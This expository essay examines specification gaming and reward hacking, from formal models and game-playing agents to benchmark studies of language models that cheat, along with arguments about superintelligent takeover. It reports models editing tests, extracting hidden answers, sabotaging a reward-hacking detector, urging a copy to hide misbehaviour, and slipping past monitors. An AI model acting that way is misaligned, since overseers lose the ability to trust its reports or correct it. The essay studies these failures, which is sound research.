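A score with an upper limit can have the same problem. GreaterWrong describes a machine whose score is 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Flooding the building scores no higher than filling the cauldron. But the machine might still build helpers that keep pouring, in case one fails, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

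Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of Russell's point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and V rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising forever. U rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and videos. It affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four quantities, and the resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into U, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. The table shows what happens if the four quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (values chosen here for illustration) and cannot fall below zero.

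| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest V | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest U | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first U and V rise together, because revenue and engagement are scarce and losing a little diversity does little harm. Once all four attributes reach 5, each further gain in U lowers V, which ends below its starting value. Someone who checked the results only during the first half would conclude that U was a good objective. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, since every pair ends with a V of 14.1.

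The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from U will be at its lowest possible value. The second theorem gives two conditions under which V must eventually fall below any given level. One condition is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is often reasonable, because people usually care less about getting more of something they already have in abundance. The other is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough to bring V that low.

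In the recommendation example, no attribute can fall below zero, so V falls only from 16 to 14.1. If U included three of the four attributes, V would instead rise to 17.3. Pursuing an incomplete objective can therefore be better than doing nothing. The danger is greatest when U leaves out something that can fall a long way, such as people's health.

The theorems also assume that nobody changes U and that the system keeps going until it can't raise U any further. They don't specify how long this takes. A weak system might never get past the point where V is highest, while a strong one could pass it before anyone measured well-being. The real world is also usually well inside its resource limits, so a discovery such as a more efficient motor can raise U without reducing the other attributes. The conflict begins only when such gains run out.

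A complete objective can also fail if it gives something slightly the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach a valuable goal by way of an intermediate stage. The goal gives a large reward, M. Each step at the intermediate stage has a true reward of −1, but the training reward mistakenly gives M/20. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. It therefore collects more training reward by staying at the intermediate stage forever, like a person who saves for a holiday, comes to enjoy saving, and never goes.

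### Why designers fail to see the option

If someone asks how to make people smile, most listeners think of jokes or good news. Making molecular smiley faces also answers the question, but few people would think of it because nobody wants it. Arbital calls this "missing the weird alternative". Designers look for ways to raise U that they would also like, so V partly guides their search. The hospital managers didn't list "stop registering patients" because they would never have thought of it as a proposal.

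Arbital's main example comes from a talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. He proposed that an AI's goal should be to keep finding shorter ways to describe what its senses take in. A scientific law is such a description, because one formula can replace a long table of measurements. Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead an AI to do science and make art.

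In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested how the AI could score higher. It could build a device that encrypts a regular string of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the result, and then reveals the key. A million encrypted digits look random at first, so the AI needs about a million digits to describe them, but once it has the key it needs only a few hundred. The AI can repeat this forever, saving nearly a million digits each time, far more than it could expect to save by doing physics or painting.

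This is one side's account of the exchange, and a few such stories are weak evidence about designers in general. Computer security experts look for weird alternatives for a living and find many. The example also shows that a person can think of a maximum the designer did not foresee. Yudkowsky thought of the encrypting device during a question-and-answer session because he was looking for a way to defeat the goal and Schmidhuber was not.

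Designers who don't trust themselves to foresee every solution can test the system, but testing won't reveal a harmful option the system doesn't have yet. In what Arbital calls a context disaster, a system behaves well during development and does harm only after greater capability gives it new options. The formal statement is the same, except that C now stands for the options the AI has during development.

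For example, the hospital system might control only the staff timetable during its trial. It would then shorten waiting times in ways that patients welcome. If the managers later let it run the registration software too, the sixth policy would become available. The trial's good results would be real, and the system would not have deceived anyone or changed its goal. A system with a goal like Hibbard's could likewise only cheer people up until it learned to rearrange molecules.

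A context disaster can also happen without a badly written objective, if a system picks up a goal in training that nobody wrote down. A sudden large gain in capability would give people no warning, whereas a smaller one might. If the hospital system could at first delete only single records, a nurse might notice a missing patient long before the system could close the register.

### Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis scenario

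LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged to compute as much as possible, and kills everyone in the process. The idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Bostrom made it well known in *Superintelligence*.

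Bostrom treats this as a separate type of failure, which he calls infrastructure profusion. The mathematicians would get exactly the proof they asked for, and the harm would come from how the AI got it. More computing power improves the AI's chance of success, and nothing in its goal counts against using the atoms in people's bodies to build more computers. It might continue even after it had a proof. *Superintelligence 12* gives the similar case of an AI whose goal is to make only ten paperclips, and which keeps using resources to become more certain that there are ten.

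On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, two independent groups said they had "full confidence" in the 17 million lines of computer-checked proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Nobody has reported that Claude tried to take over other computers.

If the proof is correct, it shows that a system can settle this problem with far less computing power than in the scenario. But Bostrom's argument applies, whatever the problem, to a system whose only goal is its proof and that can turn planets into computers. Anthropic had trained Claude to do many things besides mathematics, and Claude worked on the proof with a mathematician. No existing system can rebuild the solar system, so that option was not in M, the set available to the AI. That Claude didn't take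 it is therefore very little evidence of what a system with that option would do.

Even a system that had the option would face obstacles. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that a badly specified objective can do harm without any malice. They add that evidence for one step towards extinction is not evidence for the others, so an argument for extinction must also explain how the harm would spread, why people could not stop it, and why nobody would survive or recover.

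The proof is better evidence about capability, and many people had said in advance that it would be a warning sign. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet" (recalled in Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Yudkowsky called the result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In his full statement, which thezvi reproduces, he argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself.

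Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons normally need about 90 percent, so the uranium is not an immediate danger. But most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning, so the company could probably enrich it the rest of the way.

Häggström, a mathematician, thinks AI systems may be able to start improving themselves within months, because AI research needs much the same abilities as mathematics. He also discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepted this but replied that finding much more efficient AI methods might also prove easier than expected.

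Understanding AI is more doubtful, arguing that the skill that produced the proof may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming. A model that can solve the hardest problems in those fields might still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and wedding planning, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but a large test may take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

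Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky. He agrees that very capable AI is probably close, but thinks the proof does not make disaster more likely. He thinks it was lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world. He also argues that Claude behaved well, because it did not declare the problem too hard or steer Alpöge towards an easier one, and nobody reported that it had broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider hopes that equally trustworthy systems can now do research on AI safety.

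Snider's evidence is one project in which nobody has reported misconduct, and people outside Anthropic know little about the failed attempts. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face four months earlier. A reader also pointed out in reply to Snider that his hope assumes a reliable method of alignment exists. If none exists, or if it is much harder to find than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the same progress brings the danger closer without providing a way to prevent it.

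Yudkowsky is mostly talking about what such systems can do, while Snider is mostly talking about how they behave. A system could be as capable as Yudkowsky fears and still behave as well as Snider says this one did. Neither claim is a test of Bostrom's scenario, which requires a system with both a single-minded goal and the power to pursue it anywhere.

### Whether the system would know what people meant

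A common objection to all these stories is that a machine able to rebuild the solar system would surely know that nobody wanted it to. Hibbard himself replied to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could recognise human expressions at least as well as people can, and would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more general version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing one goal against another, so a system that destroyed the world through a simple misunderstanding would not be intelligent.

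Bostrom replies that the AI would know what people meant, but its goal would still be to make them smile. Similarly, a good swindler understands exactly what the victim wants. Pinker had drawn a similar distinction in 2014, when he objected to stories of power-hungry robots by writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" (quoted in *Superintelligence 12*). If he is right, an AI could understand an instruction without wanting to carry it out.

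A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten repeats an analogy that Yudkowsky often uses. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. People now know this, but very few try to have as many children as possible, and many use contraception. A weakness of the analogy is that our ancestors knew nothing about natural selection, so it could never have favoured a desire to do what it favoured. AI developers, by contrast, can state their intentions and reward a system for following them.

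Until language models arrived, this reply was fairly hard to test, because no machine understood people's intentions well. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in an essay called "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to express human values in a form a machine could use. But GPT-4 could already judge how good a described outcome was about as well as most people could. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than expected.

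Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on those values, because a system can predict human judgements without sharing them.

Barnett had anticipated this reply. His point was about what designers can use as well as what an AI might know. If a model can judge outcomes, designers can use its judgement as U. The hospital managers could have a language model score each policy their system proposes for its benefit to patients. The model would almost certainly reject "stop registering patients", even though nobody had thought to forbid it. This weakens the premise that people can protect themselves only against options they have considered.

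But a judgement that is reliable for ordinary plans may fail in a powerful search for the highest-rated plan. Suppose the model wrongly gives top marks to one harmful plan in every 100,000 it rates. Managers who show it 100 plans have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering this mistake. A search through 10 million plans will find about 100 such plans, and will probably choose one if few good plans get equally high marks. So even a U based on good judgement can have an unforeseen maximum. This is not a reason to prefer human judges, since they make mistakes too.

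Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against the older worry that people could never express V well enough for a machine to use. It does less to show that a system trained to score well on U will act on what it knows about V. For example, some language models have taken shortcuts in tests and then, when asked, correctly answered that the user would not have wanted those shortcuts.

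## Harmful shortcuts found by trained AI systems

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective, U, without achieving the intended goal, V. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the score is a training reward. The hospital system and the molecular smiley faces were hypothetical, but real systems gamed their objectives long before language models existed.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximize those points, and it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the score is reasonable but the game,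 simulator or computer that the system works in allows something its designers didn't intend.

### Accounts from the researchers involved

*AI Finds A Way*, published by Dharna and colleagues in August 2026, contains 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. Its forerunner, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collected similar stories about evolutionary search. In one, Claus Wilke and colleagues wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested every mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves at all when given the test's inputs.

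In one of the newer accounts, researchers used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to win small battles in StarCraft II, a war game. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents had only learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the fighting, and it was good enough to earn the reward. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

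The second account comes from NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent earned the main reward when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to it on the screen, and smaller rewards for events that a language model had rated as progress. It succeeded in 40 percent of games, while earlier methods had often failed to reach the Oracle at all.

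The researchers found that in those games the agent had stayed on the first level, hunting for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, which makes every monster on the screen keep changing to look like a different monster. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. No earlier algorithm tested in this environment had found the trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more widely and so reach rarer parts of the game.

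In the third account, Julien Pourcel and colleagues built a system called ACES to produce a varied collection of programming puzzles. The collection had a place for every combination of skills from a list of ten, and the goal was to fill as many as possible. One language model wrote a puzzle for a chosen combination. A second read the code and listed the skills it required, and that list determined the puzzle's place.

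In an experiment that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments above its code that described the puzzles as needing advanced skills, though the code was simple and involved none of them. The second model repeated these descriptions instead of analysing the code, so the collection filled up and looked impressively varied. When the researchers discovered this, they let the second model see only the code.

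Other accounts also involve language models. Google DeepMind's FunSearch produced a program that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. When one of AI Scientist's experiments exceeded its two-hour limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

None of these shortcuts did any damage beyond wasted work, but one account describes a shortcut that could have broken a machine. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion research reactor that holds extremely hot gas in place. The network kept the gas stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the researchers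 never to use that method again. The researchers retrained the network without access to those coils, and it still kept the gas stable.

The tokamak is a good small-scale example of how the same search can produce both benefit and danger. The physicists had avoided using those coils in their designs for a good reason, but nobody had written that reason into the objective. The example also shows that one harmful option can be forbidden without losing the benefit, at least when experts recognise the harm immediately.

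These accounts can't show how common such failures are, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. The organisers publicly asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached people who had told them such stories before.

Striking stories also tend to get exaggerated as people repeat them. In 2023 many newspapers reported that GPT-4 had hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, and had claimed to be visually impaired. The lie was GPT-4's idea, but as Dharna and colleagues point out, the researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and passed the messages on.

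### Experiments with stronger optimisation

Controlled experiments can show whether specification gaming gets worse as systems improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities on flawed objectives in four simulated domains. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed objective and lower on the intended one. Sometimes behaviour looked fine up to a certain level of ability and then abruptly became much worse.

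One of their simulations concerned a car joining a busy motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys for everyone, but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged into the traffic as intended. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. Merging slows the many cars already on the motorway, so the average speed was higher with one car stopped. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

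Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a similar effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To measure the harm precisely, Gao's team used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that a small model rated highly, or trained a language model to produce them. With more selection or training, the large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell.

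When they generated *n* answers and picked the one with the highest rating, the improvement by the large model's judgement followed a simple formula:

improvement = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's usual ones, and it grows slowly with *n*. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the improvement peaks at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives only three quarters of that peak improvement.

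Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better approximation of V allowed more optimisation before the answers got worse. This is encouraging, although the "human judgement" in the experiment was itself a neural network. A team at OpenAI had already produced an extreme case of over-optimisation by accident, when it overtrained a language model on a reward model that favoured positive text. The language model steered every story it was given to continue towards a wedding party.

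### Cheating in recent language models

Evaluators now usually call it cheating when a language model takes a shortcut that the person setting the task would not accept. Cheating has become common enough to spoil measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

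METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained for the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

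*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with coding tasks that models can pass only by violating their instructions. Each task has a written description and a set of automatic tests, and the researchers altered a test so that it contradicted the description. For example, the test may require 5 when the description implies that the answer is 4. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so every pass was cheating.

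GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks based on repairing real software, but only 2.9 percent of those based on short programming exercises. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined "equal" so that any answer counted as correct.

Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how often GPT-5 cheated. On exercises with two contradictory tests, it cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose instruction and 1 percent of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. On the software repairs, letting it hand the problem to a person reduced its cheating from 54 to 9 percent. Some of the cheating therefore probably came from conflicting instructions to follow the description and to write code that passed the tests. But this conflict can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 cheated on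 the repairs 54 percent of the time even under strict instructions.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents assignments in ten categories that were difficult but not obviously impossible. They made it clear that they expected honest work, but planted a clue to a way of cheating in most of the assignments. In one task, a manager assesses the agent's ability to design a protein, and a leftover file reveals where a colleague's designs are. The agent cheats if it opens the colleague's file, but not if it only notices the clue. Averaged across the categories, the cheating rate ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

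The results also bear on whether models cheat because they misunderstand what people want. In the protein task, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at the file. It opened the file in its next step. This is only one run, but it is what we would expect from Bostrom's reply to Pinker, because the model correctly described the intended goal and then acted against it.

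Reinforcement learning may be one cause of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models from the company DeepSeek that started from the same pretrained network. The model whose later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning took forbidden shortcuts in 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the other. Their training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence of a link but does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

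### What else a model learns from cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that cheating can have effects beyond spoiled test results. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

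At about the same point in training, the model began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, its private reasoning described hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12 percent of the time. Nobody had trained it to do either. A shortcut that is harmless in one setting may therefore lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

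The researchers deliberately made this result more likely by supplying the information about cheating and choosing tasks with known weaknesses. How the model interpreted cheating also seemed to matter. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other bad behaviour.

### Whether better training has lowered the rates

Some figures suggest that newer models cheat less. In *ImpossibleBench*, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 had an average cheating rate of 48.8 percent across nine of the ten categories, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 percent across the same nine. Anthropic has not shown that one change in training caused the drop, but such a large drop between two closely related models is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating must rise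 with ability.

The results for other companies' models are less clear. Phan and colleagues found that, on a matched set of tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models noticed fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they noticed. But the pattern varied by task. GPT-5 cheated more often than Astra in the writing tasks (95 percent versus 35 percent) and less often in the protein tasks (5 percent versus 70 percent).

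How often a model cheats also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated on 42 percent of tasks when it used Meta's own software and on 97 percent when it used a general-purpose alternative.

A fall in the recorded rate of cheating can also mean that people are catching less of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that evaluators often rely on a language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on runs known to involve cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cases in the short exercises but only 42 to 65 percent in the more complicated software repairs. Suppose a model keeps cheating in 20 percent of tasks, but its methods become more complicated and monitors go from catching 88 percent of the cheating to catching 50 percent. The recorded rate would fall from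 about 18 to 10 percent.

METR drew a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

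This concern is reasonable, but not every good result is a bad sign. Most categories in *CheatBench* depend on whether the agent tried to open a particular file or use a particular tool, which is harder to disguise than an intention. Opus 5.5's low score is therefore decent evidence that it cheats less in these situations. As Phan and colleagues say, though, the score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

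### From these cases to a superintelligence

Specification gaming appears in evolutionary search, game-playing agents and language models, which is strong evidence that the problem is not limited to one technique. The NetHack agent and the simulated car also suggest that better search can find exploits that weaker systems miss.

The argument about superintelligence depends on how often a model finds options that nobody has thought of, and the benchmarks mostly don't measure this. *CheatBench* tests models on shortcuts that were planted deliberately, so its results mainly show how readily a model takes a forbidden option when it finds one. The evidence on unforeseen options comes mainly from the anecdotes, which give no reliable rates.

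The small amount of damage so far is also hard to interpret, because it partly reflects how little most of these systems could affect. An agent that can only move pieces in StarCraft II can't hurt anyone. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was far from a global catastrophe. The OpenAI agents responsible were taking a cybersecurity test, and METR concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

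In most of the anecdotes, the researchers noticed the problem by watching the system or checking its results, then fixed it and tried again. This supports the hope that people can correct such errors as they go, though less so for a system whose methods people could not follow or whose first serious mistake was irreversible.

A task's difficulty may matter more than a model's average rate of cheating. Thaman found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on *CheatBench*'s writing tasks, but in mathematical research, where one of the assignments was to prove an open conjecture, it cheated 62 percent of the time. People would want a superintelligence to work on this kind of problem. A task that is hard for Opus 5.5 might be easy for a superintelligence, which would then have less to gain from a shortcut, but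 people would probably give it harder tasks.

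## Whether a smarter system's methods can be foreseen

In most of the cases above, researchers learned about a shortcut only after a system had used it. With a more powerful system, people would want to know in advance what it would do. A simple argument about chess suggests that they can't know this exactly, though they may still know the outcome.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If one of its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, he could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. None of the programmers could play nearly that well, so none of them could have predicted all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

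The difficulty of foreseeing a smarter system's methods is called Vingean unpredictability, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He had wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls that when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to think of a much cleverer character's plans before describing them.

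The programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win. As a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

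Suppose the observer always assigns a 70 percent probability to the move he thinks best, and that his forecasts are accurate on average. In a game of 40 moves, each player will play a different move about 12 times. Most of RandomBlue's 12 surprises will be mistakes, because it picks them by chance. Deep Blue plays a different move only when it calculates that the move is better, so most of its surprises will be improvements, as move 37 was.

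A person could in principle predict every move Deep Blue made by working through its program on paper, as a reader of Arbital's page pointed out. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, often for three minutes, so a person checking one position a second would need more than a thousand years to predict one such move. The page's argument that a smarter system's methods can't be foreseen therefore applies to what people can predict in the time they have. Running a second copy of the program would predict the first copy's moves only if both received the same information.

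### Why the real world is harder to contain than a game

Cognitive uncontainability is the inability to hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. Tic-tac-toe is containable because its nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, many of them mirror images of each other. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and even a superintelligence could only draw against that child. In chess, the first five moves on each side can be played in about 69 trillion ways, too many for anyone to consider.

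The physical world has far more options than chess, and people don't know all its rules. Every game is also played within it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that tic-tac-toe stays containable only if the machine can do nothing except play. If the machine could turn some of its transistors into a radio and get onto the internet, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

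In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular electrical oscillation. They had treated the circuit as a closed system, but one of the circuits the search produced worked instead as a radio receiver, picking up an oscillation from a nearby computer.

A system can also be uncontainable in one setting and containable in another. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but he can be sure it won't knock the board over, because it has no way to. That prediction would be less reliable if the program controlled a robot arm, even if it played no better.

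Bird and Layzell's search had no knowledge of radio and was far less intelligent than they were. The NetHack agent that made itself hallucinate also had much less general ability than a person. Both were unpredictable because they searched where people don't usually look. The second half of the chess argument doesn't hold for such systems either. People can be confident that Deep Blue will win, but they can't be sure whether a weak system with strange methods will succeed brilliantly or fail completely.

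Uncontainability is strong when an agent's best strategies depend on facts people don't know, so people wouldn't recognise those strategies as good even if they saw them. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. An air conditioner, however, compresses a gas, which heats it. The gas then loses that heat outdoors and becomes liquid, and the liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates indoors. Someone who saw a sketch of this machine but didn't know how pressure affects temperature would have no reason to expect it to produce cold air.

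In a recent example from computer security, researchers reported in 2014 that rapidly rereading the same rows of a memory chip could change the data in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. The next year, engineers at Google used the fault to take full control of a computer. If a security expert in 2010 had seen a program that did little but read the same two addresses millions of times, they would probably have thought it pointless and let it run.

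*Strong uncontainability* gives two arguments for expecting a superintelligence to have strategies like this. The first is that people only partly understand some domains, such as human psychology, and discoveries there have often surprised them. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have known the limits of twentieth-century technology, and there is no obvious reason to think that the present generation is the first to know all the important laws of nature.

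The same page gives two counterarguments. The first is that people know some domains very well. Chemists can be confident, for example, that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, whoever designs it. The second is based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people have seen no sign of other civilisations although the universe is large and old. Faster-than-light travel would make this even harder to explain, which is weak evidence that no intelligence can achieve it.

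The air conditioner example may exaggerate how ignorant people are today. Eleventh-century scholars didn't know the law of conservation of energy, which physicists have since tested in countless experiments. Rowhammer worked within known physics, exploiting an electrical effect that chip designers partly knew about but hardly anyone had considered a security risk. Strong uncontainability is therefore most likely in fields like computer security, biology and psychology, where knowing the basic laws is little help in predicting what large, complicated systems will do.

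### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a short proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
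4. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

The proof shows that nobody can predict every one of the system's decisions correctly, but it is consistent with someone getting only one in a million wrong. If a person's only errors were about which of two equally good moves the system would choose, that person could still perform as well as the system. So at least some of the unpredicted decisions must be better, by the system's own objective, than the ones the person expected. The proof doesn't establish how many such decisions there are or whether any of them would harm people.

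Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He compares an intelligent system to a physical process whose outcome people can usually predict without following every atom. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. Two of the examples above don't fit this rule, since a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe would surprise nobody and Bird and Layzell's simple search surprised two experts.

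His conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" goes further than the proof does. Safety depends on guaranteeing the few things people care about most, which doesn't always require predicting everything else. For example, a lift's emergency brake stops it from falling even though passengers can't predict which floor it will visit next. The comparison fails if an AI can get round its safeguards in a way its designers couldn't have recognised, so strong uncontainability is a more serious problem for safety than unpredictable moves.

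Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers only need to decide this for the program they build, and they can choose one whose behaviour they can analyse, though this is hard with a large neural network.

His paper includes several views on what people could still predict. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also thought people could forecast much about the future by working out what values the superintelligence's makers would give it. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule things out. For example, putting a two-kilogram object into low orbit takes at least 60 million joules, so no plan can do it with ten kilowatt-hours (36 million joules). Limits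 like this are more reliable than those that rest on an unproven assumption such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose

The best-known argument from unpredictability to danger is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a book in three parts, of which the first sets out the basic case. The case has four main premises:

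1. A superintelligence built with present methods would want something other than what its makers intended.
2. It could get more of what it wanted by taking resources that people need, or by stopping them from switching it off.
3. It would have options that people couldn't foresee and might not recognise.
4. The more capable side usually wins a conflict of this kind, even if nobody can say beforehand how it will win.

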